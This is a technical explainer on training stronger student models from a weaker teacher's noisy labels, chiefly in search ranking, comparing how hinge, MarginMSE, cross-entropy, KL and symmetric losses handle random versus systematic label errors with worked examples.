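# Training a stronger student on a weaker teacher's noisy labels: copied errors and the choice of loss

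## Weak teachers, strong students and how one trains the other

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph with the name of what it shows, or a question with the passage that answers it. People usually supply the labels, but another model, called the teacher, can also supply them. The model that learns from the teacher's outputs is called the student, and researchers call this procedure distillation.

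A weak teacher may be a formula that counts matching words, a small neural network, or a language model following a written instruction, and its labels will contain mistakes. A student trained on these labels sometimes becomes more accurate than its teacher and sometimes reproduces the teacher's mistakes. The result depends partly on the mistakes and may also depend on the loss function, the formula that measures during training how far the student's outputs are from the labels.

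An engineer starts with unlabeled inputs, such as a million search queries with documents that might answer them. The teacher scores every input, and the engineer stores the scores. The student then scores a small batch of the same inputs, and the loss function turns the differences between its scores and the teacher's into a single number. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the student's internal weights slightly to reduce that number, and the process repeats with the next batch. No step compares the teacher's labels with the correct answers, so when a label is wrong, the loss pushes the student towards the wrong answer just as it would push it towards a right one.

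This matters little in ordinary distillation, because the teacher is the better model. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to one small and fast enough to deploy. On a test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on the true labels alone made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's outputs, it made 74.

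There are two reasons to reverse the arrangement and have a weak teacher train a more capable student. One is that large training sets take time and money to build, as Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) point out in *BEIR*, a benchmark for search systems; only 8 of the 19 datasets they describe come with training data. Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, used a word-counting formula as the teacher because it can label millions of queries for almost nothing. The other reason is that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models teach large ones as a stand-in for that situation. They called the hoped-for result, a student that outperforms its weak teacher, weak-to-strong generalisation.

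### Search as a test bed

Much of the evidence comes from search engines, which order a collection of documents so that the ones relevant to a user's query come first. Collections can run to millions of documents, so systems usually work in stages. A fast retriever picks out some candidates, and a slower model, the reranker, puts them in a better order (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*).

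The fast retriever is often BM25, a formula that needs no training. It gives a document points for each query word the document contains, and more points if the word is rare in the collection. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, which is also corrected for document length. BM25 is a convenient weak teacher because it takes little compute and its main defect is known in advance. It is only relatively weak, since Thakur and colleagues found it a robust baseline that outperformed several trained neural systems on data they had not been trained on.

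Two measures of ranking quality recur. Mean average precision (MAP) uses the share of results that are relevant up to and including the position of each relevant document. It averages those shares within each query, then averages over queries. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the first ten results, weighting lower positions less, and divides by the sum for the best possible order. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 and its nDCG@10 is about 0.88.

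Both measures depend on records of which documents are relevant, and these records are incomplete. In MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web queries and passages, most queries have only one passage marked as relevant, although Zhao and colleagues think more are likely to exist. A relevant passage that the data marks as irrelevant is a false negative. In training, it teaches the student to rank a relevant passage too low, and in testing, it lowers the student's score for a good answer. The gaps can also favour BM25, since annotators have often used word-matching systems to find the documents they judge. When Thakur and colleagues filled in missing judgements for a collection of COVID-19 papers, systems that do not rely on word matching scored significantly better. A student that has learned to find relevant documents that BM25 misses may therefore be better than its test score indicates.

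### What a label contains, and how it can be wrong

A hard label contains only the teacher's decision, for instance that document A beats document B. A soft label also includes how sure the teacher is, as a score or a probability, for instance that A beats B with probability 0.55. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier shown a picture of a BMW. It gives tiny probabilities to both "garbage truck" and "carrot", but the first is many times larger, and a student can learn from such ratios which things resemble each other. In an experiment with images of digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the soft labels on other digits.

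The extra information from a weak teacher can show that a verdict was close to a tie, which a hard label hides, but it can also attach high confidence to a wrong verdict. BM25's scores are sums over matching words, so a wide gap between two scores doesn't guarantee that their order is right.

The kind of mistake in the labels matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose a software fault replaces four labels in ten with a coin flip. About half of those flips will be right, so about 20 labels in every 100 are wrong. These mistakes are random noise, which means they have no connection with the input. Among 100 similar pairs of documents, about 80 labels are correct and nothing distinguishes the other 20 pairs, so a student that learns a general rule will learn the rule behind the 80.

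For the query "heart attack symptoms", a good page on the signs of myocardial infarction may contain none of the three words, and BM25 then gives it a score of zero. This is a systematic error, meaning that the teacher repeats it on a recognisable kind of input. BM25 misses every document that uses only synonyms, so further labels repeat the mistake instead of diluting it. The student can easily detect whether the words match, so it can learn the teacher's rule, including the defect. When Burns and colleagues held label accuracy equal, students far surpassed labels with random flips but barely improved on labels whose errors they could easily reproduce. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends partly on the student, because a mistake with a pattern too complicated for the student to pick up behaves much like noise.

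### A gain that requires imperfect imitation

The loss rewards the student for matching the teacher, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. To outperform the teacher, the student has to disagree with it, mostly where the teacher is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so the student's lead equals the share of questions on which it corrects the teacher minus the share on which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. For example, if the teacher gets 60 questions out of 100 right and the student gets 70, the student may have corrected 15 answers and spoiled 5. The disagreement that remains after training, here 20 questions, is the misfit.

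Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a second network of identical design. As they trained the student on more synthetic images, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate on the test images. When they replaced the teacher with an ensemble of three networks, whose combined predictions were much better than the student's, accuracy rose slightly along with agreement. Matching the teacher closely is much more useful when the teacher is clearly better than the student.

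More recent work also distinguishes imitating the teacher from being accurate. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared four pairs of image classifiers and found that students agreed with their teachers about equally in every pair, although only some of the students gained from distillation. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses a teacher that lacks some of the structure of the true answer. The student can keep getting closer to this teacher while no longer getting closer to the truth. In a worse case, further training raises agreement with the teacher's labels but lowers accuracy. This overfitting to the teacher can occur even when the student never sees the same example twice.

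To express how much a student has gained, Burns and colleagues place it between two reference points, the weak teacher and a copy of the strong model that learned from true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly trained student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on truth} - \text{teacher}}.$$

With a teacher at 60%, a student trained on true labels at 80% and a weakly trained student at 70%, this gives 10/20, or 50%. The value is zero if the weakly trained student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse. The measure becomes unstable when the teacher and the student trained on true labels have similar accuracy. If that student reached only 62%, a gain of one percentage point over the teacher, which could easily be luck, would count as 50% recovered. Researchers can compute the measure only in experiments, because it requires true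 labels, which nobody can supply in the situation that motivates the experiments.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 23% on a task of judging which of two chat replies people prefer. A team of AI agents then found a method that reached 97%.

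### Three meanings of "error amplification"

People who warn against weak labels often say that the student will amplify the teacher's errors. In the plainest sense, this means the student ends up less accurate than its teacher, as happened to some of the networks that Dehghani and colleagues trained on BM25's scores.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, mean something else. They compare the student with a control, such as the same network trained without the teacher, and measure how much distillation raises agreement with the teacher. They do this separately for the inputs the teacher gets right and the inputs it gets wrong. Writing $A$ for the rate of agreement, they speak of negative asymmetric transfer when

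$$A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control}) > A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}).$$

A student can meet this condition and still be the most accurate model in the comparison. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. The control agrees with 90% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, while the distilled student agrees with 94% and 50%. Agreement is therefore 4 points higher on right answers and 10 points higher on wrong ones. The student is still 85.2% accurate, compared with 84% for the control and 80% for the teacher, because the teacher is right far more often than it is wrong. The gain in agreement is smaller on right answers partly because agreement there usually starts high and cannot rise much.

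In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained alone, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

Amplification can also mean that the student exaggerates the teacher's confidence or bias. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, looked at more than 20 combinations of models and datasets. On images, the student tended to be even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was low. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident where the teacher's confidence was high. They connect this to a bias in gradient descent, which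 learns strong patterns before weak ones. In their analysis of linear regression, distillation strengthens that bias because the labels pass through the same filter twice. If the teacher has learned 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, and the student learns the same shares of what the teacher passes on, the student ends up with 81% of the strong pattern and 25% of the weak one. Where the weak patterns are mostly noise, exaggerating the teacher's bias can make the student more accurate.

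### Two different "margin losses"

"Margin loss" can refer to two procedures that treat the teacher's scores differently. The hinge loss falls to zero once the preferred document leads by a fixed minimum. *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation* (Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced MarginMSE, which penalises every departure from the teacher's exact score gap.

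Suppose the teacher scores document A five points above document B, the student scores A two points above B, and the hinge loss requires a margin of one point. The hinge loss is then zero and doesn't change the student, while MarginMSE trains the student to widen its margin to five. If the student's margin were eight, MarginMSE would train it to narrow the margin to five, even though the student already ranks the documents in the same order as the teacher.

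Hofstätter and colleagues designed MarginMSE for ordinary distillation, with teachers that put more than 98% of the training pairs in the right order. The exact gaps between such a teacher's scores may well be worth copying. But BM25's gaps come from word counts, and MarginMSE's success with a strong teacher is little evidence that it would work as well with a weak one.

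## What each loss does with a wrong label

The damage a wrong label does depends on how strongly the loss moves the student towards it and where that movement stops, both of which follow from the loss's formula. For one query and two documents, let $m$ be the teacher's score for the document it ranks first minus its score for the other, so $m$ is never negative. Let $u$ be the student's scores for the same documents, subtracted in the same order. The student agrees with the teacher's order if $u$ is positive and disagrees if $u$ is negative.

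The slope of a loss is its derivative with respect to $u$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a negative slope moves the student towards the teacher's order and a zero slope does not change the student. If a loss depends only on the gap, its slope is also the gradient with respect to the score of the teacher's first choice, and the gradient with respect to the other document's score is the negative of the slope.

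### Formulas and stopping points for a pair

Pointwise squared error compares the student's scores $s$ with the teacher's scores $t$ one document at a time:

$$(s_A - t_A)^2 + (s_B - t_B)^2.$$

The gradient on $s_A$ is $2(s_A - t_A)$, and likewise for B, so training stops only when both scores match the teacher's. The identity $a^2 + b^2 = \tfrac12(a-b)^2 + \tfrac12(a+b)^2$ splits this loss into two parts. The first, $\tfrac12(u-m)^2$, has slope $u - m$ and depends only on the gaps between the scores. The second compares the sums of the two scores, which don't affect their order. This second part can hinder the student, since ranking models of different designs settle into different score ranges, as Hofstätter and colleagues observed.

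MarginMSE keeps only the part about the gap. The loss is $(u-m)^2$, the slope is $2(u-m)$, and training stops at $u = m$.

The hinge loss with a margin of one is $\max(0, 1-u)$. Its slope is $-1$ for $u$ below 1 and zero for $u$ above 1. The teacher's gap $m$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the hinge loss uses only the hard label.

Pairwise cross-entropy is the loss used in RankNet, a ranking method from Burges, Shaked and colleagues in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. It converts a gap $u$ into a probability with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, so a gap of 0 becomes 0.5 and a gap of 2 becomes 0.88. With a hard label, the loss is $-\log \sigma(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$ and its slope is $\sigma(u) - 1$. The slope approaches zero as $u$ grows but never reaches it, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes.

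With a soft label, the teacher's probability $\sigma(m)$ takes the place of certainty, and the slope becomes $\sigma(u) - \sigma(m)$, which is zero at $u = m$. The forward KL divergence has the same slope. Its formula is

$$\sigma(m)\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(u)} + \sigma(-m)\log\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(-u)},$$

and it differs from the soft cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't involve the student.

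Reverse KL exchanges the roles of the two models:

$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{\sigma(m)} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\sigma(-m)}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the student's probability is $u - m$. The chain rule multiplies this by $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, so the slope is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(u-m)$. Training again stops at $u = m$. The extra factor is 0.25 when the student gives both orders equal probability, and it falls towards zero as its probability for either order approaches 1.

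### A confident mistake and a near-tie

Suppose document A is the better answer, but the teacher scores B higher by 6. The student correctly scores A higher by 2, so its gap in the teacher's direction (B's score minus A's) is $-2$. The slope of MarginMSE is $2(-2-6) = -16$. The table gives the slope of each loss in this case and in two variations. In the first, the student scores A higher by 6 instead of 2. In the second, the teacher scores B higher by only 0.2.

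| Loss | Stops at | Teacher wrong by 6, student right by 2 | Teacher wrong by 6, student right by 6 | Teacher wrong by 0.2, student right by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error (gap part) | teacher's gap | −8 | −12 | −2.2 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| MarginMSE | teacher's gap | −16 | −24 | −4.4 |
| Cross-entropy, hard label | never | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.88 |
| Forward KL | teacher's gap | −0.88 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
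| Reverse KL | teacher's gap | −0.84 | −0.03 | −0.23 |

The slopes are only comparable within a row, because the engineer also chooses a learning rate, which can strengthen or weaken any loss overall. Under MarginMSE, if the student's gap on an ordinary pair is one point smaller than the teacher's, the slope is $-2$, so the confident mistake counts eight times as much as that pair. Under the hinge loss, no pair has a slope with magnitude greater than 1.

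The point where each loss stops matters more in the long run. If the student sees only the confident wrong label, the hinge loss stops once B leads by 1, while MarginMSE and both KL losses continue until B leads by 6. The hinge loss therefore limits the damage from a confident mistake, since undoing a gap of 6 takes far more evidence from other pairs. On the near-tie, the hinge loss does more damage than the soft losses, because it keeps going until B leads by 1, five times the teacher's gap, while they stop at 0.2.

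The two KL losses differ most when the student is sure of its own answer. If the student favors the right answer by a margin of 6, forward KL still pushes it toward a wrong label at almost full strength, while reverse KL has almost no effect and so protects it. But reverse KL doesn't take into account which model is right, so a confidently wrong student learns just as slowly from a correct teacher.

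All the cross-entropy and KL figures also depend on converting a score gap of 6 to a probability of 99.8%, which nothing justifies for a teacher that adds up word matches. Engineers usually divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them. A temperature of 4 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, so the choice of temperature partly determines how much harm a confident mistake does.

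### Longer lists

Retrievers often learn from a list in which one document counts as relevant and all the others as irrelevant. The usual loss is InfoNCE,

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_+$ is the student's score for the document labelled relevant and the sum runs over the whole list. Call each document's part of that sum, divided by the total, its share $q_j$. The gradient is $q_+ - 1$ on the labelled document and $q_j$ on each of the others. With only two documents this is the hard-label cross-entropy, and like that loss it never stops.

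A wrong label in a list does the most harm to the best of the rejected documents, because the gradient pushes a false negative down harder the higher the student scores it. Suppose the teacher labels B relevant, the student scores B at 1 and the better document A at 3, and three unrelated documents score 0. A has 78% of the softmax probability, B has 11%, and the unrelated documents have about 4% each. The downward push is then 0.78 on A's score and 0.04 on each unrelated document's score.

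Soft labels reduce this effect. If the teacher's shares are $p_j$, forward KL over the list has the gradient $q_j - p_j$, so A stops falling when its share matches the one the teacher gave it. Reverse KL has the gradient $q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - K\right)$, where $K$ is the current value of the divergence, and this gradient is also zero when the shares match the teacher's.

### Why some losses tolerate random flips

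A student can recover from a wrong label only because other labels counteract it. When the mistakes are purely random, the two effects cancel under a condition that can be stated exactly.

Let $v$ be the student's gap in the correct direction, and suppose chance reverses each label with the same probability $r$, below one half. The expected loss on a pair is then $(1-r)\,\ell(v) + r\,\ell(-v)$. Now assume that the loss is symmetric, which means that $\ell(v) + \ell(-v)$ equals the same constant $C$ for every $v$. Replacing $\ell(-v)$ with $C - \ell(v)$ gives

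$$(1-r)\,\ell(v) + r\,\bigl(C - \ell(v)\bigr) = (1-2r)\,\ell(v) + rC.$$

Averaged over all pairs, the expected loss (the "risk") on noisy labels is therefore $(1-2r)$ times the risk on clean labels, plus $rC$. Since $1-2r$ is positive and $rC$ is the same for every student, the student with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. For example, with $C = 1$ and 20% flips, clean risks of 0.1 and 0.3 become noisy risks of 0.26 and 0.38. The order is the same, but the difference is only 60% as large.

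Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved this for yes-or-no classification. Their proof doesn't depend on the kind of student, so it covers a tiny linear model as well as a large network. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a converse, that only a symmetric loss ranks all possible students, including randomised ones, in the same order on noisy labels as on clean labels at every flip rate below one half.

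Few familiar losses are symmetric. Squared error and cross-entropy aren't, because their values for a label and its opposite add up to more and more as the gap widens. The sigmoid loss $\sigma(-v)$ is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Its slope is $-\sigma(v)\sigma(-v)$, the same damping factor as in reverse KL, so it too has little effect on a student that is already sure. A convex loss, whose graph is straight or bends upwards, makes training easier because a linear student then has no false minima to get stuck in. Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that, apart from shifts and rescaling, the only convex loss that is symmetric is the straight line $1 - v$, which they call the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the bend.

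### Is the hinge loss symmetric?

The ranking literature often recommends the hinge loss for weak labels on the ground that it is symmetric. With a margin of one,

$$\max(0, 1-v) + \max(0, 1+v)$$

equals 2 whenever $v$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Outside that range it equals $1 + |v|$, which is 3 for a gap of 2 and 7 for a gap of 6. So the hinge loss is symmetric only for small gaps.

The claim that the hinge loss is symmetric goes back to *On the Theory of Weak Supervision for Information Retrieval* (Zamani and Croft, 2018). The proof there is correct because it assumes that every document's score lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the gap between any two scores within the range where the loss is symmetric. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (Haddad, 2022) cites this proof but lists the hinge loss as symmetric for gaps of any size. *Generalized Weak Supervision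 for Neural Information Retrieval* (Lien, Zamani and Croft, 2023) also repeats the result without the limit on scores. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) classifies the hinge loss as not symmetric, which is correct for models with unrestricted scores, including most neural rankers.

The two advantages claimed for the hinge loss are also in tension. It limits confident mistakes because it goes flat once the gap passes 1, but it is symmetric only where it has not gone flat. Within that symmetric range it is identical to the unhinged loss, so only the limit on the scores curbs confident mistakes.

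Capping the loss at 2 makes it symmetric everywhere, because the sum is then 2 for every gap. Half of this capped loss is called the ramp loss. Its slope is zero when the student disagrees with the label by more than 1, so in the worked example, where the student was right by 2, the teacher's mistake would have had no effect on training with the ramp loss.

### From single labels to rankings

Zamani and Croft wanted to explain why a student trained on a word-matching formula's labels can rank documents better than the formula. They treat the labels for a whole list of $n$ documents as a single labelling, which has $2^n$ possible values if each document is either relevant or irrelevant. A ranking loss is symmetric if its values over all $2^n$ labellings add up to a constant. Any loss built from pairs is symmetric if the loss on each pair is symmetric.

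Zamani and Croft's main theorem says that the best student on the weak labels is also the best on the true labels, provided that the teacher mislabels a list with probability below $(2^n-1)/2^n$. For ten documents this is 1,023/1,024, so the theorem allows a teacher to mislabel 99.9% of all lists. The limit is this high because the theorem also assumes that every wrong labelling of a list is equally likely. In a list of ten, the teacher must be as likely to mislabel all ten documents as to mislabel only one particular document. Zamani and Croft concede that this uniform noise assumption is strong and often fails in practice, and it is Haddad's main objection to the theorem.

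A second theorem lets the error rate vary with the input, as it does when some queries are harder than others. The guarantee is then weaker. For a single pair with error rates of at most $r_{\max}$, it takes the form

$$R(\text{student trained on weak labels}) \le \frac{R(\text{best possible student})}{1 - 2r_{\max}},$$

where $R$ is the risk on true labels. For lists, $2^n/(2^n-1)$ replaces the 2. If the best possible student has a risk of 0.05 and the teacher errs on at most 40% of labels for any kind of pair, the bound is 0.25. At 45% it is 0.5, and at 50% there is no bound at all. A teacher that always misses synonyms has an error rate near 100% on the pairs where synonyms matter, so the theorem tells us nothing about it.

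If the best possible student has zero risk, the bound is also zero, and noise that varies with the input does no harm as long as every error rate stays below the limit. Zero risk is a demanding condition for the hinge loss because, with scores between 0 and 1, every relevant document must score exactly 1 and every irrelevant one exactly 0.

Zamani and Croft also tested the theory by randomly flipping labels in MQ2008, a public set of search queries whose documents come with 46 precomputed features. They trained a small network whose scores lay between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Hinge and absolute error are both symmetric on this range. As the flip rate rose from zero to 45%, ranking quality fell significantly with squared error and cross-entropy but held up with hinge and absolute error. When the flip rate varied from query to query, all four losses did much worse once the maximum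 rate passed 70%, but hinge and absolute error still did substantially better than the other two above that rate.

Haddad replaces the assumption about lists with a more natural one. Each document's label is wrong with a probability that depends only on whether the document is really relevant, which Haddad calls class-conditional noise. Training uses the pairs in which one document carries the label "relevant" and the other "irrelevant". Suppose that half of all documents are relevant and each label is right with probability 0.9. Then 81% of these pairs are in the right order, 1% are reversed, and in the other 18% both documents are in truth equally relevant. A symmetric loss averages $C/2$ on those equal pairs whatever the student does, because it is pure chance which of the two carries which label. The noisy risk is therefore

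$$0.81R + 0.01(C - R) + 0.18\cdot\tfrac{C}{2} = 0.8R + 0.1C,$$

and the order of the students is again unchanged.

Haddad shows that RankNet's cross-entropy lacks this property. If 10% of the pair labels are reversed, a perfect ranker whose score gaps are all 20 has an average loss of 2.0, because each reversed label has a loss of about 20. A useless ranker that gives every document the same score has a loss of only 0.69, so the perfect ranker looks worse. This is a problem when choosing between finished models by their loss on noisy data. It matters less in training, where the student can shrink its gaps. With gaps of 2.2, the same perfect order has a loss of 0.33, well below the useless ranker's.

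In Haddad's tests with linear models on four datasets, a symmetric version of RankNet's loss tended to be best at high noise, and the ordinary losses were competitive at low noise. A symmetric loss applied to single documents did badly on two of the datasets at every noise level, even with clean labels. Haddad suspects that the loss was too hard to minimise, a common problem with non-convex losses. The theory also requires the same noise level for every query, and Haddad notes that there is no guarantee if the level can vary freely.

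### With enough data and a flexible student, random flips are harmless

Symmetry guarantees that noise leaves the best student unchanged, but a loss can lack symmetry and still produce the right order. Suppose the true gap for a kind of pair is $m$ and chance reverses its sign with probability $r$. With unlimited examples and a student that can give this kind of pair any gap it likes, MarginMSE settles at the average of the labels,

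$$(1-r)\,m + r\,(-m) = (1-2r)\,m.$$

If the true gap is 5 and 20% of the labels are flipped, the learned gap is 3. This is too small, but the right document still comes first, and only the order matters in a ranking.

The other losses settle at different values on the same side. Reverse KL also ends at 3, as does pointwise squared error if the flip exchanges the two documents' scores. The hinge loss ends at its margin of 1. Hard-label cross-entropy ends at $\log\frac{1-r}{r}$, which is 1.39, and forward KL ends at 1.36. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the corresponding values for hard labels. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove more generally that if the student is completely unrestricted, random flips do no harm under any loss whose minimum on clean data has the right sign. All the losses here meet that condition.

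So random flips alone are no reason to choose hinge over MarginMSE. The two losses give different results only if the student is too limited to fit every kind of pair separately, the data are finite, or the mistakes have a pattern.

### Limited students

Long and Servedio (2010) proved the best-known result on limited students in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. They study boosting, which combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote, but their argument also applies to any model that computes a weighted sum of features. They consider convex, smooth losses, such as hard-label cross-entropy, that never rise as the gap between the labeled class's score and the other class's score grows, and that approach zero for large gaps. For each such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, they construct a dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly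 when trained on clean labels. The model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels gets half the examples in that dataset wrong.

The dataset has four examples. In ranking terms, each is a pair of documents described by two features, and the first document should rank higher. The first document's features minus the second's are $(1, 0)$ for one pair, $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ for two pairs, and $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ for the last, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. A student that uses only the first feature ranks all four pairs correctly.

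With $\gamma = 0.023$, hard-label cross-entropy and 20% flips, the student would need a large weight on the first feature to rank the small pairs with any confidence. But that weight would give the first pair an enormous gap, and so an enormous loss on its flipped copies. The student therefore keeps the first weight low and lowers its total loss on the small pairs through the second feature, where the last pair's difference of $5\gamma$ outweighs the $-\gamma$ of the two identical pairs. The loss is lowest at weights of about 1.5 and 5.9, which misrank both of the identical pairs.

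Long and Servedio's definition excludes the hinge loss, because it has a corner, and squared error, because it rises again for large gaps. The hinge loss still fails on this dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, it is lowest at weights of 1 and 8.5, which rank the same two pairs wrongly, although clean labels would have given a perfect ranking. This could not happen if the hinge loss were symmetric for all gaps.

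MarginMSE behaves differently. For a flip rate $r$, write the student's gap as $(1-2r)w$. The expected loss is then

$$(1-2r)^2\,(w-m)^2 + \text{a constant}.$$

The noisy problem is the same as the clean one, except that every gap is smaller by the same factor. A linear student can shrink all its gaps by shrinking its weights, so it learns the same ranking as it would from clean labels. The same is true of any network that can freely rescale its scores. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit Manwani and Sastry with the matching result for squared error with yes-or-no labels.

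However, a loss can be immune to noise and still produce a wrong ranking. If the teacher gives a gap of 1 for all four pairs, no linear student can reproduce those gaps, and the closest fit ranks the two identical pairs wrongly, so MarginMSE fails on them even with clean labels. If the teacher's gaps follow the first feature (1 for the first pair and 0.023 for the rest), MarginMSE finds the right ranking at any flip rate below one half. With a limited student, its success therefore depends on whether the teacher's gap sizes are sensible.

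The unhinged loss has a similar weakness. It tolerates random flips with any student, and it ranks the four pairs correctly. For a linear student, though, it amounts to averaging the examples, and a few large examples can dominate the average. Two pairs that differ by $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -4)$ are easy to rank from the first feature, but a student that uses their average, $(1, 3)$, as its weights ranks the second pair wrongly even without noise. Long and Servedio later examined the accuracy of this loss in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021).

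It is debatable how much this matters for modern networks. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that the linear student causes Long and Servedio's failure, rather than the convexity or boosting that researchers have blamed. They extend the failure to a wider family of losses, then show that it disappears when the student is a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, even with the same losses and style of training. Large neural rankers are much closer to these flexible models than to a linear one, so the dataset of four pairs is weak evidence that cross-entropy will fail for them.

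### Finite data

A symmetric loss keeps the students in the right order, but it multiplies the differences between them by $1-2r$, and smaller differences take more data to detect. For the simplest symmetric loss, which just counts mistakes, Haddad derives a bound in which keeping the same guarantee takes $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as much data. That is about 2.8 times as much when 20% of the labels are flipped and 25 times as much at 40%.

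A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the loss affects this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). They took 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits with labels that usually favoured the larger digit, reversed some labels at random, and trained a network on the pairs for a hundred passes. They then measured how often the network scored the larger digit higher on new pairs.

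| Loss | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, hard label | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

Hinge does no better than cross-entropy here, as expected if it is not symmetric for unrestricted scores. The ramp loss differs from hinge mainly in having a ceiling, and it is 13 points more accurate at 40% flips. This is probably because hinge's gradient stays at full size on a reversed label until the network has fitted it, while the gradients of ramp and sigmoid fall to zero or close to it when the network's score is strongly opposed to the label. Accuracy drops least with the unhinged loss, by 16 points at 40% flips, but without flips it is already 12 points lower than with cross-entropy. An unrestricted network with unlimited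 data would also have found the right order with cross-entropy or hinge, so most of the differences in the table probably come from the limited data and the way each loss trains the network on it.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic setting. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 pairs of chat replies, making only one pass through the pairs during preference training. A second model judged whether its replies were more helpful than reference replies. On one of the two datasets, the model trained with cross-entropy won 60.3% of these comparisons with no added flips and 55.5% with 40% flips. With the sigmoid loss, it won 63.3% and 60.7%. On the other dataset, the gap between the two losses at 40% flips was only 2.5 points. A network that sees each pair once has less opportunity to memorise it, which may explain why the flips lowered cross-entropy's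 results much less than they did with the digits.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The proofs of noise tolerance all assume that mistakes occur at random, but weak teachers' mistakes rarely do. A teacher's confidence can also be related to its mistakes. For example, if ten pairs look alike to the student, it has to give them all the same gap. In one case, the teacher orders seven pairs correctly with a gap of 1 and three incorrectly with a gap of 6. In another, it orders four correctly with a gap of 6 and six incorrectly with a gap of 0.2. The table shows the gap the student ends up with under each loss, with positive numbers for the correct order.

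| Loss | 7 right by 1, 3 wrong by 6 | 4 right by 6, 6 wrong by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, hard label | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| MarginMSE and reverse KL | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| Forward KL | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The hard-label losses follow the majority of the teacher's labels. MarginMSE and reverse KL follow the average gap, so three wrong labels with large gaps can outweigh seven correct ones with small gaps. Forward KL averages probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1 however large the gap is. It favors the correct answer in both of these cases, though only narrowly in the first.

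The choice between hinge loss and MarginMSE therefore depends largely on the teacher. If the teacher's wide gaps are usually right and its mistakes are mostly near-ties, MarginMSE makes good use of information that the hinge loss discards. If the teacher makes its mistakes with wide gaps, as a word-matching formula can when the better document uses only synonyms, the hinge loss is safer. An engineer can find out which is true by having people check a few hundred of the teacher's labels, then comparing its error rates at wide and narrow gaps.

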